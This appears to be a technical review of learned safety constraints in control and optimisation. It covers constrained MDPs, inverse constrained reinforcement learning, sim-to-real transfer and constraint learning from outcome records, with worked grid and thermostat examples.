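# Learned constraints in physical and economic systems: from simulation to real-world deployment

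## What a learned constraint is and what has to transfer

A constraint is a condition that a system's behaviour must meet whatever other goal the system serves. For example, a lift must not carry more than its rated load, even when many people are waiting. Most constraints are given, meaning that an engineer or a regulator chooses the quantity to limit and the threshold, and the controller receives both. With a learned constraint, an algorithm estimates the form of the rule or its threshold from data. Engineers use learned constraints when nobody can state the rule exactly, or when the exact rule takes too long to compute. They often do the learning or the testing in a simulator, a computer model of the system, before they rely on the result in a robot, a building, a power grid or a market. Errors can come from the learned rule, which may not match the real requirement, and from the simulator,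 which may not match how the real system behaves.

### Given limits and learned ones

Both kinds of limit often stand side by side in one problem. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, describe a planner who chooses a list of decisions $x$ for the highest payoff, subject to

$$Ax \le b \quad\text{and}\quad \hat f(x) \le d.$$

The inequality $Ax \le b$ expresses the limits that the planner can write down explicitly, such as a budget or a stock of material. The function $\hat f$ is a trained model, for instance a neural network that estimates how much of a resource the decisions will use, and $d$ is the upper limit on that estimate. The hat marks $\hat f$ as an approximation of a true function $f$, for which the planner either has no formula or has one that optimisation software cannot handle.

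In a power grid, a generator's maximum output is a given constraint because the manufacturer states it. It is harder to determine whether the whole grid would remain stable after a disturbance. Solar and wind plants connect through power electronics that can destabilise the grid, and a grid that relies on them has less inertia to steady its frequency after a fault. Testing every candidate schedule with a detailed dynamic simulation is too slow for real-time decisions. *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (Xu, Chu and Teng, 2025) describes a common solution, which is to train a model to judge the stability of an operating point and then add that model to the scheduling problem as an inequality beside the ordinary operating limits. Researchers have used decision trees and several types of neural network for this. The algorithm learns the form of the limit, and if its training labels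 come from a simulation, it also inherits the simulation's errors.

In the economic example, the constraint's form is known but its values have to be estimated. In *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization*, Saez-Gallego and Morales (2016) model a pool of buildings whose electricity use responds to price. The pool is treated as if it chose, in each period, the consumption with the greatest benefit net of price, subject to a minimum and a maximum total load. The utility doesn't know these limits, so Saez-Gallego and Morales estimate them from past prices and measured load, and let them vary with factors such as the weather and the time of day.

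Saez-Gallego and Morales's estimation method may produce bounds that rule out consumption that really happened. Infinitely wide bounds would contain every observation, so the method penalises slack between the bounds and the observed load as well as observations that fall outside. It sets the balance between the two penalties by choosing the value that forecasts best on held-out data. This is reasonable for a forecast, but more of a concern when the estimate is used as an operating limit or a commitment. In *A Data-driven Bidding Model for a Cluster of Price-responsive Consumers of Electricity* (2015), for example, the estimated parameters make up the pool's bid in the market. Saez-Gallego and Morales tested their forecasts on simulated buildings with heat pumps, so their results provide little evidence about the limits of real ones.

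### Decisions in sequence

Unlike the planner above, which decides once, a controller such as a thermostat or a robot decides repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it makes its next decision. The state, $s_t$, is the situation at step $t$, and the action, $a_t$, is what the controller does at that step. The policy, $\pi$, is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state. The dynamics, $p$, are the way the state changes in response to actions and outside influences. A simulator replaces the real dynamics with an approximation, $\hat p$, that a computer can run as often as needed.

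The usual mathematical frame for limits in this setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. Each step earns a reward $r$ and may incur a cost $c$. In the robotics example that As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give, the reward encourages the robot to reach a goal while the cost registers collisions with obstacles. The designer looks for the policy that solves

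$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \ell .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over runs, which differ because starting states and outside influences differ. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The total discounted cost of one run is its cost return, and $\ell$ is the cost limit. Keeping cost separate from reward means the designer doesn't have to decide how many completed deliveries a collision is worth, but someone still has to define what counts as a cost. The constraint is learned when $c$ or $\ell$ is itself an estimate.

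### A limit on average and a limit at every step

The CMDP restricts an average, so a controller can satisfy the constraint despite occasional severe violations. Suppose that the cost of a day in an office is the number of hours above the permitted temperature, that the limit on expected cost is half an hour, and that there is no discounting. A controller that keeps the office cool on 95 days out of 100 and lets it overheat for ten hours on each of the other five has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, which satisfies the constraint. The five bad days may all be heatwave days, because the average is also taken over starting conditions and mild days can offset hot ones. Discounting adds a further distortion by giving later violations less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 carries less than one per cent of the weight of the same violation at the start.

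*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) makes the general point that even the best possible solution of such a problem can contain individual runs that break the underlying rule. More training cannot remove these violations, because the problem as posed allows them.

A hard constraint must hold at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines one version, in which a policy is admissible only if $c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le w$ for every transition it can produce, where $w$ is the maximum cost allowed for any single step. One of the paper's examples is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass rests on a stable surface, so a single drop violates the constraint even if the average number of drops is low.

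A limit on expected cost becomes a hard constraint when costs are never negative and the limit is 0, because then no run may incur any cost (leaving aside events of probability zero). Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) define their problem this way in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, but they cannot train with a limit of exactly zero. Their learned classifier gives every action a score strictly between 0 and 1, so every action has some cost and no policy could meet that limit. They use a very small positive limit instead. The training code therefore uses an expected-cost constraint in place of the hard one in the problem definition, a difference worth checking for in any system claimed to provide hard safety.

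Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method poses a hard constraint but estimates from data which states and actions are safe, so they judge the trained policy by experiment. On simulated quadrotor and fixed-wing aircraft tasks, a comparison method that limited only expected cost allowed more unsafe behaviour, while older methods built on hard limits tended to be more cautious than necessary. The tests used a given safety condition and no real aircraft, so they compare how well each method enforces a correct rule in a known environment. They do not measure the effects of constraint error or the sim-to-real gap.

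### Where the rule comes from and what moves

Researchers learn constraints from three kinds of material: expert behaviour, labelled outcomes and simulated failures.

Expert behaviour can help an algorithm learn a rule that people obey but cannot easily write down. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task as using records of what experts did to infer the implicit constraints they adhere to. Anwar and colleagues illustrate it with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but the expert takes the upper one because the lower bridge has a lion on it in the real world, though not in the simulator. An algorithm that compares the expert's detour with the available reward can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without learning why.

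Labelled outcomes are past decisions paired with their results. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) use such data to fit a model $\hat h$ to the unknown relation $h$ between decision and result, then require the predicted result to fall in an acceptable range.

Simulation can supply examples of failure, which are usually rare in expert demonstrations and plant records. A controller can fail thousands of times in a simulator using only computing time, and an algorithm can learn from these failures which states and actions lead to them. How well what it learns applies to the real system depends on how closely simulated failures match real ones.

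Whatever the constraint's source, what moves to the real system may be the constraint itself, which engineers hand to a new controller, perhaps on a different machine. It may instead be a safety filter, which checks each proposed action while the system runs and replaces those judged unsafe. Zhao and colleagues describe such a monitor as a lower layer beneath a policy that optimizes only for its task. Or it may be a policy that an algorithm has trained to obey the constraint, as in the work of As and colleagues, who train wholly in simulation and then run the policy on a robot it has never controlled. In this last case, the constraint survives only as a tendency in the policy's choices, so an engineer who later finds that the threshold was half a degree off cannot correct it by changing a number.

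The constraint looks like the most portable of these, since a rule such as "do not hit the tree" does not depend on the vehicle. Anwar and colleagues report that constraints learned by their method transfer to agents with other bodies or other rewards. However, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a learned constraint can depend on the demonstrator's vehicle. A careful driver avoids both the tree and every position and speed from which hitting it is inevitable. An algorithm given only safe demonstrations cannot tell these apart, so it learns the larger region, whose size depends on how well the demonstrator's vehicle steers and brakes. In their simulations, a sluggish version of a car-like robot produced a larger forbidden region around the same obstacle than an agile version did.

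According to their analysis, a constraint learned from a sluggish machine restricts an agile one more than necessary, but a sluggish machine can use a constraint learned from a perfectly agile one without harm. The second result assumes that someone trains a new policy for the sluggish machine under its own dynamics. A filter that only blocked the last step into the forbidden region would not protect a slow machine, which may be unable to avoid the region well before that step.

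### Constraint error and the sim-to-real gap

Here, constraint error means the difference between a learned constraint and the real requirement it represents. In the notation of Ovalle and colleagues, a decision $x$ can satisfy the learned condition on $\hat h(x)$ and still fail the same condition on $h(x)$. The sim-to-real gap is the difference in dynamics and starting conditions between the simulator and the real system. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that some gap always exists because no simulator is perfect. For robot arms, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists actuator delay, gear play, friction and contact between bodies as causes. Many simulators also simplify contact and use coarse time steps to save computing time, so the resulting motion can look right but be physically wrong.

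In an invented example, an office must not exceed 27 °C, but an algorithm has estimated the limit from past complaints as 27.5 °C. Engineers tune the cooling controller in a simulator that makes the room 1 °C cooler than the real one under the same settings. Because cooling costs money, the tuned controller keeps the simulated room exactly at the learned limit of 27.5 °C. The real room is then at 28.5 °C, which is 1.5 °C above the actual limit. Constraint error accounts for 0.5 °C of this excess, and the sim-to-real gap accounts for the other 1 °C.

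| What the engineers correct | Real temperature | Excess over 27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| The simulator only | 27.5 °C | 0.5 °C |
| The learned limit only | 28.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Both | 27.0 °C | none |

Each part of the error takes different evidence to detect. A thermometer in the real room reads 28.5 °C against a supposed limit of 27.5 °C, which reveals the simulator's error of one degree. To find the other half degree, somebody has to check the requirement itself by asking the occupants or reading the lease, because even a perfectly accurate thermometer cannot reveal it.

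The errors can also cancel. If the learned limit were 28 °C and the simulator overestimated the room's temperature by 1 °C, the real room would sit at 27 °C and the field trial would look perfect. If the engineers later corrected the simulator and retuned the controller, the real room would rise to 28 °C and exceed the true limit.

The same accounting works for a CMDP. Write $J_C(\pi;c,p)$ for the expected cost return of a policy under cost function $c$ and dynamics $p$, with hats for the learned cost and the simulated dynamics. Then

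$$J_C(\pi;c,p)-J_C(\pi;\hat c,\hat p)=\big[J_C(\pi;c,p)-J_C(\pi;\hat c,p)\big]+\big[J_C(\pi;\hat c,p)-J_C(\pi;\hat c,\hat p)\big].$$

The left side is the real cost minus the cost that the engineers saw in simulation. The first bracket compares the real and learned cost functions under the real dynamics, so it measures constraint error. The second compares the real and simulated dynamics under the learned cost, so it measures the sim-to-real gap. The two errors are harder to separate when the constraint was learned from simulated failures, as a grid's stability limit may be, because a fault in the simulator then affects both brackets.

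Published guarantees tend to cover only one bracket. As and colleagues build on domain randomisation (training across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters) and prove, under stated assumptions, that their policy keeps its expected cost within the limit on the real system. They assume that the real and simulated worlds have the same cost function and distribution of starting states, and differ only in dynamics. Sharing a cost function is not a problem when the constraint is given rather than learned. In the office example, though, a guarantee of this type would at best hold the room to 27.5 °C. Ovalle and colleagues work on the other bracket. They bound the probability that a decision breaks the true constraint despite passing their strengthened version of the learned test, and their bound does not involve a simulator's dynamics.

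Average error is a poor guide to either part once a controller searches for the best action, because the search tends to pick actions that the model's errors make look better than they are. In a building with many rooms, the controller would reduce cooling first in the room that the simulator wrongly predicted to be coolest.

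## Inferring constraints from expert behaviour

When people obey a rule that leaves them worse off, their behaviour is evidence of the rule, as the expert's detour around the lion's bridge was. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this evidence systematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, while the inverse task is to infer from finished behaviour what problem it solves. In the usual version, the algorithm receives demonstrations, the reward function and a simulator, and has to find the missing constraint.

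Researchers mostly test these methods by hiding a known rule from the algorithm, generating demonstrations that obey it, and comparing the learned constraint with the original. These tests measure constraint error directly, but they somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because a computer-generated expert pursues the reward that the algorithm assumes and a human may not.

### From demonstrations to a constraint

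Anwar and colleagues begin with a model of the expert. Write $\tau$ for one complete run, $r(\tau)$ for its total reward and $\mathcal C$ for the set of forbidden state-action pairs. The model gives each run the probability

$$P(\tau\mid\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb 1_{\mathcal C}(\tau)}{Z_{\mathcal C}},\qquad Z_{\mathcal C}=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta r(\tau')}\,\mathbb 1_{\mathcal C}(\tau').$$

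The indicator $\mathbb 1_{\mathcal C}(\tau)$ is 1 if the run $\tau$ avoids everything in $\mathcal C$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how good the expert is. At $\beta=0$ the expert picks at random among the permitted runs, and as $\beta$ grows the expert nearly always picks the best one. This is called the maximum-entropy model because it assumes nothing about the expert beyond a preference for reward. In this form it holds only when the dynamics are deterministic, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge.

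For $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$, the average log-likelihood of a candidate set is

$$\mathcal L(\mathcal C)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\beta r(\tau_i)+\log\mathbb 1_{\mathcal C}(\tau_i)\big]-\log Z_{\mathcal C}.$$

A candidate constraint that forbids something an expert did has a log-likelihood of minus infinity. Any other candidate changes the likelihood only through $Z_{\mathcal C}$, the total weight of the runs that remain possible. Forbidding a high-reward run that the experts did not take removes a large term from $Z_{\mathcal C}$ and makes the demonstrations much more probable under the model, while forbidding a low-reward run makes them only slightly more probable. Most of the problems with these methods arise because forbidding a run that no expert took never lowers the likelihood.

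On a small discrete problem, an algorithm can start with an empty set and keep adding whichever state-action pair raises the likelihood most, as Scobee and Sastry did in the earlier work that Anwar and colleagues extend. A robot's states and actions are continuous, so there is no list to go through. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace the indicator with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. The score of a run, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the scores of its steps. The gradient used to train the network is approximately

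$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where $\hat\tau_1,\dots,\hat\tau_M$ are runs of a policy trained under the current constraint. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a policy in the simulator to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Run the policy and record what it does.
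3. Update the network with the gradient above, which raises the scores of the experts' runs and lowers those of the policy's runs.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the policy behaves like the experts.

In the first rounds, the policy takes the shortcuts that the experts avoided, and the network learns to give those shortcuts low scores. The retrained policy then finds the next-best shortcut. Once its runs resemble the demonstrations, the two sums cancel and the network stops changing.

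Step 1 is itself a constrained problem. Anwar and colleagues solve it by adjusting a price $\lambda$ on violations:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)+\tfrac1\beta\mathcal H(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)]-\ell\big).$$

The entropy term $\mathcal H(\pi)$ rewards variety in the policy's choices and keeps the policy consistent with the maximum-entropy model. The penalty weight rises while the expected cost exceeds the very small limit $\ell$. Training a new policy for every network update would be slow, so the algorithm reuses old runs for several updates. It weights each step by the ratio of its new score to its old score, and stops when the old and new policies differ too much.

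To stop the network from forbidding too much, Anwar and colleagues add the term

$$R(\theta)=-\delta\sum_{\tau}\big|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big|,\qquad 0\le\delta<1,$$

summed over the demonstrations and the policy's runs. It charges the network for every run that it marks down, so the network does better to explain the demonstrations with a small constraint set. The charge applies only to runs that an expert or the policy has actually made. In places that neither has visited, the network's output is extrapolation.

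### A three-by-three grid

An invented example that can be worked by hand shows what the likelihood can and cannot determine. An expert tries to get from A to C by moving up, down, left or right between neighbouring cells, and loses one point per move.

| A (start) | B | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I |

The expert goes A–D–E–F–C, which takes four moves. The route A–B–C takes only two, so an expert who wanted to save moves would have taken it if B were allowed. B must therefore be forbidden, and D, E and F must be allowed because the expert used them. We can't infer whether G, H and I are allowed, because any route through the bottom row takes at least six moves and a good expert would avoid it either way. Each of these three cells could be forbidden or allowed, so eight constraint sets fit a perfect expert's behaviour equally well.

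The maximum-entropy model allows for imperfect experts, and this changes the result. There are eleven routes from A to C that never enter a cell twice. Counting only those, the expert's route has the following probability under different constraint sets:

| Forbidden cells | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| B | 71.1% | 99.3% |
| B and H | 100% | 100% |
| B, G, H and I | 100% | 100% |

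Forbidding B accounts for most of the increase in probability, as it should. With $\beta=1$, though, forbidding H as well raises the probability from 71 to 100 per cent, because such a careless expert would sometimes have gone through the bottom row if it were allowed. An algorithm that only maximises likelihood will therefore forbid H just because the expert did not go there.

A penalty for each forbidden cell prevents this. At $\beta=1$, forbidding B raises the log-likelihood by 2.07, and then forbidding H adds 0.34, so with any penalty between those two values the algorithm forbids only B. However, the penalty reflects a preference for short explanations and provides no information about H, so if H is a stairwell, the algorithm wrongly classifies it as safe.

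The mistake doesn't show while the robot travels from A to C, but the direct route from G to I runs through H. On that trip, the robot will take a needless detour if it has wrongly learned that H is forbidden, or fall down the stairs if it has wrongly learned that H is allowed.

The inference also depends on the reward being correct. Suppose B is open but going through it carries a three-point penalty. The expert would make the same detour, and an algorithm whose reward function omitted the penalty would infer that B is forbidden.

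### Demonstrations from many tasks

If the same expert also went from G to I through H, that one short run would show that the bottom row is permitted. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) build on this idea by looking for a single constraint that fits demonstrations of many tasks with different, known rewards. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is serving food or clearing the table.

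Inferring constraints from expert behaviour can be set up as a game. One player chooses a constraint that penalises the learner's policies as heavily as possible relative to the experts'. For each task, a policy player maximises reward within the current constraint. In this game, single-task learning becomes over-cautious because a learner that explores widely occasionally visits every reachable state, so the constraint player gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit.

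Kim and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks. The simulator let the robot pass through walls, but the experts treated them as solid. The published maps divide the maze into a hundred cells, 36 of them wall. A network trained on one task marked all 36 as wall but also marked 15 of the 64 open cells as wall, enough to block more than half of the ten tasks. A network trained on all ten tasks together matched the true map in every cell.

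Training ten networks separately and then combining their outputs left 16 open cells marked as wall when the outputs were averaged, and 33 when the most cautious output was used for each cell. Each network had marked false walls in places its one expert never went, and combining the outputs kept many of them. With pooled data, a single visit on any task counts as evidence that a cell is open.

The number of tasks needed depends on what the learned constraint is for. Kim and colleagues prove that recovering an arbitrary cost function exactly, up to scale, requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs. None of the policies may be a blend of the others, and the constraint must restrict each one. The three-by-three grid has nine cells and four moves, so it would need 36. They conclude that exact recovery is the wrong goal for realistic problems, because a robot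 only needs the constraint to be right where some reward will lead it. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but also with the square of the required precision. This guarantee is an average over tasks, so it doesn't cover a robot given a kind of job absent from the demonstrations.

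### When the reward is unknown

In recordings of traffic, nobody knows which driver was late for work. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop the known reward and assume instead that every demonstration is safe. They describe a way of behaving by a list of discounted totals, $\mathbf f(\pi)$, for features such as speed, position and unsafe events, and assume that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two drivers both keep such a sum below its limit, then so does any behaviour whose totals are a weighted average of theirs. The set

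$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\ \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i^*),\ \ \lambda_i\ge0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

built from $k$ demonstrated policies $\pi_i^*$ therefore contains only safe policies. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this property: for any policy outside $\mathcal S$, there are rewards and costs that explain all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe.

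This method deliberately permits only what the experts did and averages of it, a restriction that Kim and colleagues set out to avoid. They object that a learner confined to blends of old behaviour cannot generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The method did better than that objection suggests in tests by Lindner and colleagues, who learned constraints from simulated cars turning left and right at a crossroads, then asked for a policy that drove straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, the method found safe policies with high reward. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy that met the constraints, and the car fell back on a default controller that waits before the junction, which is safe but gets no reward. The constraints also held when the researchers replaced the defensive drivers around the car with aggressive ones, while a baseline that copied the demonstrated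 policies became unsafe.

The proof assumes that the chosen features capture everything that matters. For example, if the real requirement depends on cyclists and no feature records them, a policy can lie inside $\mathcal S$ and still be dangerous.

### Soft limits, confidence and asking for more

Many real rules tolerate a little violation. Drivers occasionally drift over a lane marking, and under the hard-constraint model a single recorded drift implies that drifting is always allowed. A soft constraint with a positive limit on the cumulative cost avoids this, because one costly step no longer breaks the rule. However, the demonstrations then carry less information, since a cell the expert enters may still have a cost that fits within the limit. Doubling every cost and the limit also leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged, so behaviour alone can't determine the scale of either.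 Gaurav and others developed a method for soft constraints in 2023 and evaluated it on highway driving trajectories, which puts it closer to real behaviour than most work in this field. Lindner and colleagues object that it assumes a fully known reward, which they consider unrealistic beyond basic highway driving. The true constraint behind recorded traffic is also unknown, so such a test can show that a learned policy drives acceptably but can't measure the error in the learned constraint, as a test can when the experimenters set the rule and hide it from the learner.

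A Bayesian version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning gives a probability for each possible constraint set instead of a single answer. In the grid, with a perfect expert and no prior reason to prefer any set, it would give B a 100 per cent probability of being forbidden, and G, H and I 50 per cent each. An engineer who accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of entering a forbidden cell would keep the robot out of the bottom row, and would know this was because it was unclear whether those cells were forbidden.

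Confidence also depends on how much data is available for each demonstrated behaviour. Lindner and colleagues derive how many recorded runs of each policy are needed to keep the excess over any limit below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ with a chosen probability. The number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance requires four times as many runs.

When the uncertainty about a constraint is known, an algorithm can use it to choose which demonstrations to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly picks a start and a goal and requests a demonstration between them. It models the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It then draws several plausible constraints from that model and uses them to find the requests that should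 reduce the uncertainty most. In the grid, it would request a trip from G to I. This takes the expert some effort but doesn't require anyone to enter a forbidden cell, because the expert knows the rule and will go round.

### Learning without a simulator or unsafe data

The training loop that Anwar and colleagues use requires an environment where a partly trained policy can violate constraints. They name plant controllers as a case where even a basic simulator is hard to build. The obvious alternative is to learn from existing logs, but ICSDICE, the main earlier method for this, needs a second set of records from policies that may have violated the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only the safe demonstrations.

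One method first fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions over a short stretch, predicts the results with the model, and keeps the variations that would have earned more reward. If the expert was optimal and the predictions are right, each of these variations must break the constraint at some step, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The training therefore treats them as examples of violation, although they were only simulated. This doesn't identify which step broke the constraint, so the method raises the average cost of the whole variation.

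The other source of information is the mathematics of optimal solutions. Where an expert's route is optimal and a small change would improve the reward, either the dynamics or a limit must prevent that change. Formally, each step has a multiplier $\lambda_t\ge0$ that measures how hard the constraint $c(x_t,u_t)\le0$ pushes on state $x_t$ and action $u_t$, with

$$\lambda_t\,c(x_t,u_t)=0 .$$

A constraint's multiplier is zero wherever the expert is not at the limit, so it is demonstrations running along the limit that show where it is.

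If the form of the rule is known and only one number is missing, very little data may be enough. Zhang and colleagues recovered a limit of −2.98 from a single demonstration of a simulated running robot that had to stay above −3 on a track. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, they got −2.05, which rules out nearly a full unit of safe ground. ICSDICE, given the same form of rule, estimated the four-legged robot's limit at −3.99. That error is about the same size, but it is dangerous because it would have let the robot almost a unit into the forbidden zone.

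The task is harder when the form of the constraint is unknown. On four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues scored each learned forbidden region by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area covered by the two. Their method averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. Because the methods' outputs were on different scales, the researchers marked the worst-scoring 15 per cent of the map as unsafe for every method. This tests whether a method gets the region's shape and location right, but not how much of the map to forbid. An engineer who doesn't know the true map would still have to choose that threshold. In one maze, a planner using the map learned by their method spent 4.2 per cent of its time in the true forbidden region, compared with 17.4 per cent using the ICSDICE map. A planner with the true map still spent 1.8 per cent of its time there, because the controller following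 its route cut corners.

The dynamics model is trained only on safe behaviour, but the method relies on it most in situations the expert never entered. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut would earn a higher reward, the algorithm will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist, and using a better simulator at a later stage won't remove it. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the dynamics model among their method's limitations, and they ran all their experiments in simulation.

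### What transfers to another machine

A learned constraint is more useful than a copied policy only if it still works when the agent or task changes. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of the region $x<-3$, then applied it to two other simulated agents: the same robot with two legs disabled, and a simple point-like robot rewarded for driving in a circle. Both reached expert-level reward under the learned constraint. Constraints from two comparison methods also prevented every violation, but the agents then earned less reward than agents trained without the constraint. An agent can avoid violations by hardly moving, so a low violation count means little without the agent's reward.

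To transfer the constraint network to the point robot, Anwar and colleagues had to retrain it on position alone, since the two robots have little else in common. This restriction helped because a network whose only input is position cannot learn a rule about leg angles that would make no sense on another body. However, choosing that input required someone to know that position was what mattered.

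Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, address a different obstacle to transfer, which is that a learned constraint often includes part of the task. If every demonstration ends at the same shelf, "stay near the shelf" can be mistaken for a safety rule. Their algorithm first infers one overall reward that explains the demonstrations. It then attributes as much of that reward as possible to the task, using features the designer has named as task-related, and treats the remainder as the constraint.

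They tested it on carrying an object across a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. In simulation, they trained it on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and ran 6,000 trials with three kinds of object. Its success rate reached 89.1 per cent, and with new objects it was up to 72 per cent ahead of the next best method. Gaurav's soft-constraint method and the method of Anwar and colleagues performed similarly on familiar starts and goals, but both succeeded much less often with new objects.

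Jang and colleagues then used a real Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints. They recorded 16 demonstrations with the bar, learned the constraint, and had the arm carry a new T-shaped object. A camera tracked the tray and the object, and a system of motorised wires set the object upright after each fall. The arm carried both the bar and the T-shaped object without large tilts. In another trial, they collected the demonstrations and trained the policy in simulation. The real arm then moved a ball along a new curved wall, keeping a steady distance from the wall.

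These trials matter because so little of this research has reached hardware, but they support only modest conclusions. Jang and colleagues describe the robot results qualitatively and give no success counts, so the tray constraint's failure rate is unknown. The expert was a policy that the team had trained for six hours on a hand-written limit, not a person with an unstated sense of how to carry a tray. The tray trial therefore tests whether a known rule can be learned from demonstrations and applied to a new object. It doesn't test the sim-to-real gap, because the arm learned on the real tray. The wall trial did cross that gap, but with a rule about distance that the simulator could represent easily.

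Against these successes stands the earlier point from Qadri and colleagues that safe demonstrations cannot separate an obstacle from the demonstrator's danger region, the larger set of states from which hitting it is inevitable. They prove this by showing that both rules have the same best policies, and then prove that the learning procedure settles on the larger region. In an idealised single round, the best classifier gives a state $s$ the cost

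$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{0}(s)}{\rho_{E}(s)},$$

where $\rho_0$ and $\rho_E$ are how often an unconstrained learner and the expert visit $s$. The cost is infinite wherever the expert never goes.

The second proof assumes that the expert visits every state outside the danger region at least occasionally. Real demonstrations leave some of these states unvisited, as in the bottom row of the grid, and the same formula then marks them as forbidden too. The theorem therefore describes the best case, in which the learned region matches the demonstrator's danger region exactly. Qadri and colleagues ran simulations with a single round obstacle and about 200 demonstrations for each car, and the learned regions resembled those they computed directly from the dynamics. They attributed the remaining errors to places the experts had not covered.

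A constraint learned from one vehicle can be too strict for another. At 20 m/s, a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, while a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25. A constraint learned from careful lorry drivers forbids being within 50 metres of an obstacle at that speed, so a car that follows it keeps 25 metres further back than it needs to.

In the other direction, Qadri and colleagues claim that a constraint learned from a moderately agile machine will also make a sluggish one too cautious. This does not follow from their own assumptions, since they take the agile machine's danger region to lie inside the sluggish machine's. A lorry that starts braking at 50 metres stays out of its own danger region, so it also stays out of the car's smaller one, and the car's rule does not restrict it further. A constraint from a moderately agile demonstrator therefore transfers as harmlessly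 as one from a perfectly agile demonstrator, provided that the learned regions are exact and, as before, that someone trains a new policy for the slower machine.

This also helps explain why the earlier transfer tests went well. Qadri and colleagues note that research on inferred constraints commonly uses agile systems, for which the danger region and the obstacle nearly coincide. They suggest learning constraints on features that do not depend on the machine, much as Anwar and colleagues did by keeping only position. For future work, Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. That would remove the lorry's extra 25 metres, but it would not help with a place like cell H, which every demonstrator has avoided for no reason.

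## Learning limits from labelled outcomes and optimising within them

An expert who always avoids a place leaves no evidence about whether it is dangerous. Records of decisions and their results can provide this evidence because they may include failures. A hospital, for example, may know which doses past patients received and how many of those patients became seriously ill. Optimisation researchers use the term "constraint learning" for learning limits from such records.

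### From records to a limit

Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, describe the whole procedure and provide software for it:

1. Collect past decisions and their outcomes, along with circumstances that the planner cannot change, such as the patients' ages.
2. Train several kinds of model to predict the outcome, and keep the one that predicts best on data held back from training.
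3. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and add the condition $\hat h(x)\le\tau$ to the optimisation problem, where $\hat h(x)$ is the predicted outcome of decision $x$.
4. Run a solver, which searches for the best decision that meets this condition and all the given constraints.

If the model predicts a number, such as the share of patients with severe side effects, the planner can change the limit on that number at any time without retraining. The alternative is to label each record acceptable or unacceptable, train a classifier on the labels, and require a predicted probability of at least, say, 0.5 that the decision is acceptable. This is the only option when the records contain only passes and failures. However, the limit is then built into the classifier, so changing it requires relabelling the data and retraining.

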